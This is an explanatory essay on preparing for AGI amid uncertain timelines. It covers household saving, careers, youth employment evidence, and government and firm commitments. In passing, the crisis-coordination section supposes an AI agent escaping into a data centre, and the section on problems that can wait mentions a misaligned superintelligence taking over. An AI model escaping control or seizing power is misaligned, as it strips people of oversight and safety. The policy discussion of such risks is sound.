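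### When wages disappear but property still counts

The "rich or dead" argument leaves out a third kind of future, in which AI does most work, wages collapse, and people live on what they own. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) explores how wages could collapse even though two centuries of automation have raised them.

The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money would still be useful because even a very rich economy has limited resources to divide. AI would also make money more powerful, since people with money could buy excellent work without finding and persuading talented people to do it. Redistribution isn't guaranteed, because governments look after their citizens partly out of a need for skilled workers, and AI would reduce that need. The essay cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which found that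 large reductions in inequality came only from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics.

However, the essay is mainly about power and accepts that governments could prevent poverty with a basic income. It makes a good case that money will still matter, but a weaker case that an ordinary person's savings will.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models people's reasons to save before transformative AI arrives. In the model, AI then replaces all human workers, and each household receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth. The parameter λ sets how strongly wealth counts. A household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI labour than a household of average wealth if λ is 1, 21% more if λ is 2, and 46% more if λ is 4.

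Every household in the model therefore saves to gain a larger share, but because they all do it, nobody's share grows and everyone has less to spend. When λ is 1, this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Real households don't seem to behave this way, since the workers most worried about AI in the Boston Fed's survey were more likely to expect to save less. Maresca acknowledges that most people probably don't share the forecasts held by households in the model.

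In deciding how much to save, the risk of losing future wages can easily outweigh the chance that savings won't matter. Suppose the person in the savings example would normally earn 60 later. Without AI, the best plan is to save 20 and spend 80 in each period. The table shows how the best amount to save changes with the person's beliefs.

| Later wage of 60 | No wage, but savings count | Savings don't matter | Best amount to save |
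|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 18 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 41 |

In the second row, someone who believes in "rich or dead" does best by saving nothing. A 10% chance of losing all wages is enough to bring the best amount to save almost back to normal, partly because logarithmic utility treats having nothing to live on as infinitely bad. If the government paid everyone 20 in the future without wages, the best amount in the third row would fall from 18 to 8. How much to save therefore depends on what people expect from governments as well as from AI.

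### Save more, save less or stop saving

*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) advises people to build up substantial savings before wages collapse. Others save somewhat less, using the proportional rule above. John-Clark Levin leans further towards spending in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*. He thinks people in their thirties or younger are usually better off spending a dollar today than after 2050.

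Elon Musk said on a podcast in January that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away" for retirement in 10 or 20 years' time, because "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects AI and robots to produce such abundance that everyone can have whatever they want.

| Advice | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Save more (Todd) | Wages collapse, and property keeps its value |
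| Save in proportion to the chance of a normal retirement | Savings either matter as usual or not at all |
| Spend instead of saving for after 2050 (Levin) | AGI arrives within about a decade, and goes very well or very badly |
| Stop saving for retirement (Musk) | Abundance arrives before the person retires, and everyone gets a share |

Musk's advice relies on the most assumptions and is the most costly to follow if they are wrong. If the 35-year-old pays in £300 a month at 5% growth, the pension will be worth about £271,000 at 67. Someone who waits until 45 to see whether Musk was right, and then pays in the same monthly amount, will have about £139,000. A person who saves unnecessarily gives up some holidays but can still spend the money later.

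Levin's claim is only about retirement, and it still allows for saving that gives people more flexibility in the next few years. In the comments on the post, a reader objected that $1,000 invested now might become $1 million by 2040. Levin replied that few people can expect such returns. If a small group ended up owning nearly everything, the difference between having $100,000 and $107,500 invested would hardly matter. This is a good reason not to cancel a family holiday to buy shares, but it doesn't apply to saving enough to live on for a year without work.

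Todd's advice also depends on when wages fall. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd described a model from the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold even after AGI arrives, then crash years later. If that is right, workers will have some very well-paid years to save, and scrimping on today's wages would be a mistake. Nobody knows whether those years will come or who would still have a job.

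### Choices that lock up money

The faster the world changes, the more useful it is to be able to change a plan. Suppose solar panels cost £8,000 and save £800 a year for 25 years. Ignoring interest, they save £20,000 in total. If there is a 5% chance each year that they become worthless, for instance because electricity becomes very cheap, the expected saving falls to about £11,000. At 10% a year it falls to about £6,700, which is less than the panels cost, so the household would be better off not buying them.

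Pensions also lock money away, sometimes for decades, so a worker who expects trouble within ten years may need accessible savings more than a larger pension. But if an employer matches every pound, the worker gets twice as much for the same contribution. Paying in can then be worthwhile even if the pension is only about half as likely to matter as it would need to be without the match.

Todd suggests that long-term, fixed-rate debt could be profitable in an AI boom. A household that borrows at 4% for 25 years would gain if interest rates later rose to 10%, because it could earn more on its savings than it paid on the loan. But it would still owe the payments if it lost its wages, so this kind of debt suits people with enough savings to keep paying and is dangerous for those who rely on a job that AI may take.

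### Skills that last

Workers, like firms, gain most from skills that carry over to the next tool. A marketing assistant who knows the quirks of one AI image generator may have to start again with the next version, but the ability to find out what customers want should stay useful through many changes of software.

Todd told Qureshi that the most valuable skills will be hard for AI to automate, will make AI more useful, or will produce things that people want much more of, such as healthcare. Skills are also safer if customers value the human contact itself, as in caregiving.

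Automating part of a job can increase demand for the people who do it. Todd gives the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. Even if AI did all of that instantly, each radiologist could handle at most 50% more work, and Todd puts the actual gain at 20% or 30%. The number of radiologists employed in the US has risen, and they earn around $500,000 a year. Similarly, cash machines halved the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and total teller employment rose for 20 years until customers began banking on their phones.

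Todd doesn't recommend that most students who could become consultants retrain as plumbers, because the difference in pay is still large. If consultants earn £70,000 and plumbers £40,000, and consultants' pay falls by 4% a year while plumbers' rises by 2%, plumbers will earn more after about nine years. That would happen sooner if consultants' pay fell abruptly, so the advice assumes fairly gradual change. Todd does think that someone who was already undecided now has more reason to choose a trade than before.

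Even a lasting skill may also fail to protect workers from competition with AI. A student who learns accounting rules from a textbook can use them for decades, but AI can learn them from the same textbook. Research on young workers suggests that textbook knowledge may already be losing value.

### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

The most prominent evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company that serves about one in six American workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to compare occupations in which AI could do or speed up many tasks with less exposed ones. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was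 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

About half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs have gone. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the change came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. Employment fell among young workers whose jobs rely on knowledge that people can write down and teach, and rose among experienced workers whose jobs rely on knowledge gained through practice. This is a problem for graduates, because people usually get that practice in entry-level jobs.

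Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology firms, and a labour market with little hiring or firing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and accounted for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the differences began before many people used generative AI. They call their results suggestive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

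A general hiring slowdown could produce a similar pattern. Someone hired at 24 soon turns 26 and leaves the youngest group, so that group shrinks if firms hire less at every age. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research that raises this possibility.

Earlier recessions also hit young workers in the kinds of industry now exposed to generative AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public records to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. Young workers' employment in exposed industries recently fell by about 16% relative to the other groups, compared with about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but this time their employment seems to have held steady. In a separate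 government survey, the relative fall for young workers was 12% by one method of calculation and 2%, indistinguishable from chance, by another.

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should have risen. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed didn't change the result. Both findings could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as an analyst may take a job in a shop, and unemployment figures don't show that.

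Results from other countries are mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but fewer contracts ended too. Firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no decline in early-career employment linked to AI adoption, and a study that linked the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of junior software engineers.

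There is fairly good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, but much weaker evidence that AI is the cause. The cause matters to a graduate who is thinking of taking a master's degree and trying again in two years. If firms have cut back temporarily, waiting may help, but if AI is replacing junior work, there may be even fewer jobs by then. Getting work experience during the degree helps in both cases but doesn't guarantee a job. One engineering graduate told NPR that roughly 450 applications had led to 19 interviews and no offers (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026).

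### Long training and early specialisation

The longer a course takes, the more likely it is that AI will have changed the job before the student qualifies. If an occupation has a 10% chance each year of losing its extra pay, the chance that the extra pay lasts until the student qualifies is 81% for a two-year course and 53% for a six-year one. The six-year course must therefore lead to about 1.5 times as much extra pay to be equally attractive, even before counting four more years of fees and lost wages. If the annual chance is 5%, it must lead to about 1.2 times as much.

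The medical student may face a lower yearly risk than most, since the law limits who can treat patients. The student can also wait until the early 2030s to choose a speciality. Specialising early makes more sense when it leads to paid work quickly, because the worker can earn something before the job changes.

Todd gave Qureshi three timelines, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that a person's career stage should affect which one they prepare for. A senior official who wants to influence AI policy can do a lot before 2029, but a new graduate has little influence yet and may achieve more by building skills for a later date.

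### Children, parents and health

Levin advises people not to rush into having children, because he expects fertility medicine to make pregnancy in one's forties about as routine in the 2030s as it is in one's thirties today. This is risky, because a couple who wait from 35 to 43 may never have the children they wanted if the forecast is wrong. If it is right, they gain some time to find stable work or a better home. The decision matters most in the milder future, where medicine improves slowly, and that alone makes the weighting rule count against waiting.

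Levin's other suggestions cost less and don't depend much on the forecast. People can spend more time with elderly relatives, who may not live long enough to benefit from new treatments. They can copy family photographs to a drive that isn't connected to the internet, in case a cyberattack destroys the originals. Friendships are valuable in any future, and may also help people find work if customers come to pay mainly for human contact.

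Levin also thinks patients should treat a doctor's "never" as "not for 5 to 20 years", and be warier of dangerous treatments today. This caution may be sensible for someone whose condition is stable, but a patient who is getting worse could miss a treatment that already works.

### Who can follow this advice

Much of this advice assumes that people have money to spare. In the discussion of the post, Levin guessed that most readers could invest a six- or seven-figure sum before AGI, and treated this as a small amount. Todd recommends citizenship of a country likely to control AI wealth, such as the US, and a safe place to live outside the city. Few people can choose their citizenship, and a cleaner who leaves the city may lose their job.

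Many households lack even a basic reserve. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had set aside three months' expenses, down from 59% in 2021. Fewer than half could cover an expense of $2,000 or more from savings. For someone with £50 a month to spare, the choice between AI shares and a pension hardly matters. Paying off a £1,000 credit-card debt at 24% saves £240 a year in interest, whatever happens to AI.

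Career advice for well-paid workers doesn't transfer easily to low-paid workers either. A consultant can move towards work that relies more on personal relationships and stay well paid. A care worker already does that kind of work for a low wage, and may not be able to afford two years of training for anything else. Employer-funded training costs the worker less, but the employer decides whether to offer it. Most low-paid workers can't save enough to replace a lost wage for long, so they depend far more on unemployment benefits and public retraining than on any personal plan.

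## What can organisations and governments commit to before the uncertainty is resolved?

A care worker who can't save a year's wages can still get through a year without work if the government has already passed a law to extend benefits and hired teachers for retraining courses. The government has to start on both before anyone knows whether the job will disappear. It therefore needs commitments it can defend to people with very different forecasts, and so do firms that take on trainees or sign contracts.

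### Is it worse to prepare too late than too early?

A common argument for starting now compares the costs of two mistakes. Sarma and colleagues set out its premises:

- If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe. Companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators might improvise confused rules.
- If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s has only paid early for testing, expertise and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

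One inequality combines the two premises. Preparation is worth its cost if:

p × D + V > C

Here p is the probability of a crisis, D is the damage that the preparation would prevent, V is what the preparation is worth whether or not a crisis happens, and C is its cost. Suppose a government estimates a 5% chance of a crisis in which a £100 million testing programme would prevent £1 billion of damage. The expected value of preventing that damage is £50 million, so to be worth more than it costs, the programme must provide over £50 million in benefits whether or not the crisis happens, such as by helping ministries avoid bad software.

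The second premise is the weaker one, because V can be negative. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over start-ups. Rules can also hold back open-source developers, block defensive uses of today's AI, and discourage research, though nobody will ever be able to count how much. If the £100 million paid for a licensing scheme that also cost businesses £80 million, the scheme would have to prevent more than £3.6 billion of damage to be worthwhile.

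D is only the damage that a particular proposal would prevent. If there is a 5% chance of a crisis that would cost £1 trillion, a programme that would reduce that loss by a thousandth is worth £50 million on average. Counting the whole loss would give £50 billion for any proposal, which is how the argument can seem to justify any amount of spending.

Nobody can estimate D well for a crisis that has never happened. V is easier to judge, which is a good reason to start with preparations that have other uses. Sarma and colleagues do accept the unequal-costs argument for security testing, because being surprised by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building the means to test for it too soon.

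### Measures that are useful on any timeline

Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. For governments, these include technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if powerful AI is coming soon, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't.

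"Useful on any timeline" is a slight exaggeration, because a testing team that takes two years to recruit won't help with a system that arrives next year. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they propose may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right, and they advise governments to prioritise those they can carry out quickly. They also want steady support for AI research and computing infrastructure regardless of timelines. People who want to slow AI down would dispute this recommendation, since it assumes that faster progress is desirable.

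The table applies the division to five policies. The lead times are rough estimates, and a determined government could beat some of them.

| Policy | Lead time | Does its value depend on the timeline? |
|---|---|---|
| A government team that tests AI models | One to two years to recruit staff and agree access | Very little |
| Regular data on AI and jobs | One to two years, and longer to see a trend | Very little |
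| Longer unemployment benefits | Two to three years for the law, local rules and payment systems | The system is useful in any recession, but the amount it pays out depends on events |
| Retraining capacity | Two to four years to design courses and hire teachers | A core staff is useful anyway, but the number of places and the subjects depend on which jobs go |
| Strict licensing of new AI models | One to three years | Yes: it is worth most if dangerous AI arrives soon |

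The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net because it reduces the harm of losing a job for any reason. A government can therefore build the system for paying unemployment benefits now, without predicting what AI will do, and spend most of the money only if unemployment rises.

Retraining is harder to prepare for, because spare places cost money even when nobody uses them. Suppose a region can retrain 2,000 people a year and 10,000 office workers lose their jobs at once. If the region then takes three years to double its capacity, it will need four years to retrain everyone. Having the extra 2,000 places ready would cut this to two and a half years, but at £8,000 per place per year, they would cost £16 million for every year they stood empty. A cheaper compromise is to design the courses and sign up part-time teachers in advance, then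 rent classrooms if the jobs are lost.

### Surviving a race for AGI

National security planners have a similar problem, but they must also consider how rivals will react. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that countries may race dangerously if they expect the first to build AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the US make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

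The idea draws on the Cold War, when both superpowers built forces, such as missile submarines, that could survive a surprise attack. Neither side could expect to win by striking first, so each had less reason to try. Similarly, a country whose power grid and data centres can withstand an AI-assisted cyberattack has less to fear from a rival that leads in AI for six months.

The strategy works only if a country can survive being behind. If the first AGI could disable every rival's defences within days, resilience might not be enough. Defences can also frighten other countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a nuclear power with a perfect missile shield, which could attack without fear of retaliation. Its rivals might therefore strike before the shield was finished. Stronger protection for a power grid is unlikely to have that effect, but new weapons to counter China's AI-enabled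 forces might.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. This combination could calm the fears that a purely national defence might cause, but restraint needs China's cooperation. The US can start building resilience without China, a considerable advantage while neither side trusts the other.

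### Which problems can wait for better AI?

Some people argue that governments can leave most preparation to future AI. They reason that a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals will take over and other plans won't matter, while one that does share them can solve the remaining problems better than people could today. On this view, the only urgent task is alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend.

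MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, searching for new drugs by hand today mainly helps patients in the meantime. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait:

- **The problem may come before the solution.** A small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and would then control the more advanced AI that might have stopped them.
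- **People may settle the rules early.** Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years.
- **Some work takes time even with excellent AI.** Governments have to negotiate treaties, and officials need time to learn enough to judge the advice that AI gives them.
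- **Countries may agree to share only while they don't know who will win.** A guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources is worth more to most countries than a 20% chance of everything. Once one country has won, it has little reason to share.

The last point assumes the winner would keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very hard, but they think AI could help.

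Their test is also useful for ordinary policies, because a government can apply it to each part of a project separately. For example, paying longer unemployment benefits requires both a law and new software. AI may be able to write the software in a few days by 2029, but it can't pass the law or negotiate with state governments. The government should start with the law and leave the software until later, unless its current system is so old that nobody could adapt it in an emergency.

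Officials also need to be able to use the AI when it arrives. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that US and British civil servants working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. A finance ministry that needs 18 months to approve a new system couldn't use it in a three-month crisis. The ministry can agree security terms and train staff now, without predicting which model it will need.

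A critic on the EA Forum objects that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume people can align or control superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. The objection matters most for plans that take effect after superintelligence arrives, such as sharing its benefits. If there is only a 30% chance that people will keep control, those plans lose 70% of their expected value. Preventing people from using earlier AI to seize power would still be worthwhile, and so would slowing progress, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider.

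### Deciding who does what in a crisis

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and neglect what companies and governments should do together if prevention fails. Each company has triggers for its own actions, but the others don't know how it will respond.

Plans that are sensible on their own can clash. Suppose a cloud company plans to shut down a data centre if an AI agent escapes there, while a power company plans to fight the same agent with defensive software that runs in that data centre. Both plans could pass an internal review, and the two companies would discover the conflict during the attack.

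Mengesha proposes a public "Scenario Response Registry" that would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel writes a set of crisis scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies state what would make them act in each scenario, what they would do, and what money and staff they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
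4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need changing.

Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to government contracts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

Knowing what others will do can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose five companies can build a shared emergency system that would save each of them £40 million, but only if each pays £20 million. If a company thinks each of the other four is 80% likely to pay, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Its expected saving is about £16 million, so it won't risk £20 million. If published commitments raise its confidence in each of the others to 95%, the chance that all four pay rises to 81%, and its expected saving rises to about £33 million. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing enough when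 they didn't know where the danger threshold was, even though they understood the stakes.

The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha identifies several ways it could fail. Companies might file impressive plans that they can't carry out, or persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Officials might mistake a complete set of documents for readiness. A detailed plan for defending a power grid would also help an attacker. Mengesha suggests restricting access to the plans and starting with willing participants in one country or industry. A small trial among ten power and cloud companies would cost little and show fairly quickly whether their plans conflicted in important ways.

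### Commitments that firms can undo

Firms can apply the same reasoning to smaller decisions. Suppose an insurer is considering a £3 million AI claims system that has a 50% chance of saving £5 million and otherwise saves nothing. Buying it outright loses £0.5 million on average. The insurer could instead run a £0.5 million pilot and spend another £2.8 million only if the pilot succeeds. Staging the investment makes the full system 10% more expensive, but the average result becomes:

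0.5 × (5 − 2.8) − 0.5 = £0.6 million

This assumes the pilot's result is correct. Good tools can lose money at first, so a two-month pilot may measure only the initial disruption.

Klarna reduced its staff gradually, a documented example of a staged commitment, whereas Commonwealth Bank tried to cut jobs in one step and had to reverse its decision.

Short contracts limit how much a firm loses when a better tool appears, but only if it can move its data. A firm can reduce its dependence on one supplier by keeping records in a format that other systems can read and by running a day's work through a competing supplier's product once a year. If the test takes three weeks to set up, the firm's right to leave at a month's notice is less useful than it appears.

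A trainee intake is hard to restart. Suppose an accounting firm spends £75,000 on training each recruit over five years, and a shortage would cost it £150,000 for every qualified accountant it lacked. Another trainee is worthwhile if the firm is more than 50% likely to need them. If the partners are 95% sure they will need one new accountant in 2032, 70% sure they will need a second and 40% sure they will need a third, they should take two trainees this year. A firm that used to take four can reasonably halve its intake, but stopping altogether would make sense only if it expected automation to be so rapid that it probably wouldn't need even one.

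### What governments and AI companies have prepared

In the US, several lawmakers have introduced bills to help workers if AI takes their jobs. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes one that Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced on 23 October 2026. Under the bill, benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with a current standard of up to 26. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would also require every state to offer at least 26 weeks by January 2028, and create "transition wages" for people who retrain.

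The 8.5% threshold doesn't require anyone to prove that AI caused the job losses, but it could miss a crisis in a few occupations. If 300,000 office workers lost their jobs in a workforce of 10 million with 4% unemployment, the rate would rise only to 7%, and none of them would qualify for the full 52 weeks.

According to supporters, Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax the technology industry to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" for training and a stronger safety net (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Three House Democrats introduced another bill in August to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI (Office of Representative Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). A bipartisan pair of senators is making a more modest effort to improve data on AI's effects on the workforce (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data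 on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

These proposals don't give any worker money yet. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Better data may be the easiest to agree on, because it costs relatively little and people who disagree about AI can all use it.

Governments have made more progress on testing and research. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluate AI systems, and the British institute has piloted testing models before release. The US government's AI Action Plan set up a hub to study AI's effects on work and plan for different levels of impact. However, Sarma and colleagues say that the organisations testing AI, including these two, lack the resources to keep up with its development.

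In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it describes its findings as preliminary. Holding an exercise is also a much smaller commitment than funding a plan.

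Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for a political backlash after an AI disaster. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

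According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. Having proposals ready could save months when Congress needs to act quickly, though it wouldn't repair physical damage, such as a disrupted water supply. Prepared proposals could also let the companies responsible for a disaster shape the response to it, especially if nobody else has written an alternative.

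### Why preparation is under-supplied

AI companies have an obvious interest in the laws that follow a disaster, but a company that pays to make the whole economy more resilient gets only a small part of the benefit. Mengesha argues that companies therefore invest too little in resilience. They also prefer vague plans to precise ones, because a clear promise to act limits how freely they can bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

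The accounting firm faces a smaller version of the same problem with its trainees. Once they qualify, a rival can hire them without having paid for their training. If every firm relies on others to do the training, there will be few qualified accountants to hire.

Politicians may have to fund preparations that are more likely to be needed after they leave office. Suppose a minister has four years left in office and a new benefits system takes three years to build. If there is a 10% chance of mass job losses each year, the chance that the system will be needed is 10% in the minister's last year and 65% over the following ten years. The minister would have to find the money, but a successor would probably get the credit. If the job losses never came, opponents could call the system a waste.

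Often nobody has clear responsibility for preparing. If AI replaces 50,000 office workers, the labour ministry pays their benefits, the education ministry runs the retraining courses and the finance ministry controls the budget. Another ministry may be encouraging firms to adopt AI. Each can reasonably say that preparing for the whole problem is somebody else's job. Xavier warns that when responsibility for AI is this diffuse, public bodies tend to swing between using it too little and experimenting without control.

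Other fields have reduced this problem by assigning responsibility in advance. Mengesha points to US agencies that each lead the protection of one sector, such as energy, and to international health rules that require countries to report dangerous outbreaks within a set time. A government could make one minister responsible for AI-related job losses and require a yearly report on how long it would take to pay 100,000 new claims. A law that extends benefits automatically would also help, because a future government would have to repeal it openly to avoid paying.

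Such commitments carry their own risk, since a government that commits to the wrong programme may find it hard to stop. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to pass policies that can help workers today. That argument is strong for unemployment benefits, which people need in every recession, but weaker for 20,000 places on a course in a skill that AI may learn before the trainees do.
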